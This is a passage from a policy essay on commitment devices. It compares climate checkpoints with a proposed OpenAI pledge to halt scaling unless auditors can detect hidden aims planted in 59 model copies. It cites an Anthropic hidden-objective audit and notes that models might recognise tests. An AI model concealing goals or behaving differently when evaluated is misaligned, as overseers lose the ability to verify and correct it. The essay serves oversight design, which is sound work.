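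The checkpoint falls 15 years before the deadline, leaving time to act, and it measures the technology directly. NewClimate Institute, a German research group, recommends similar measures for companies, such as the share of zero-emission vehicles in a carmaker's sales, because companies can more easily improve their reported emissions through accounting. It found that five or fewer such indicators could often cover most of the supply-chain and customer emissions of carmakers and technology, fashion and food companies.

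Because the fallback applies to the industries that need the technology, they have a reason to help develop it, but they would also fight the rule. A later parliament could repeal the rule, but that would take a public vote.

For AI, OpenAI's plan to have automated researchers solve alignment lacks a checkpoint that would trigger its fallback of withholding further scaling. A firmer version might read:

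> OpenAI will train more capable models only while it can check them for hidden aims. It assumes that automated researchers will improve these checks as fast as models improve. Before effective compute reaches four times that of the last model tested, outside assessors will plant hidden aims in 59 copies of OpenAI's best model and mix them with clean copies. If OpenAI's methods miss any of the 59, or wrongly flag more than a tenth of the clean copies, it will not start a larger training run. Until its methods pass, it will use at least half of its research computing power to improve them. It will publish every result within 30 days. If it starts a larger run anyway because of a rival, it will announce this before training starts and still use at least half of its research computing power to improve its methods until they pass.

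The number is 59 because a method that misses one hidden aim in 20 has only about a 5 percent chance of finding them all. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a method misses fewer than one in 20. The exercise is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

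Passing the test would not prove that a model is safe, because planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and a capable model might recognise that it is being tested. But a developer that can't find the aims its assessors planted has little reason to trust its checks for others. The last sentence of the pledge allows for the most likely failure, in which a rival pulls ahead and OpenAI decides not to wait. OpenAI would then have broken no rule, but the public would know before the training began, and half the research computing power would still go to the checks.
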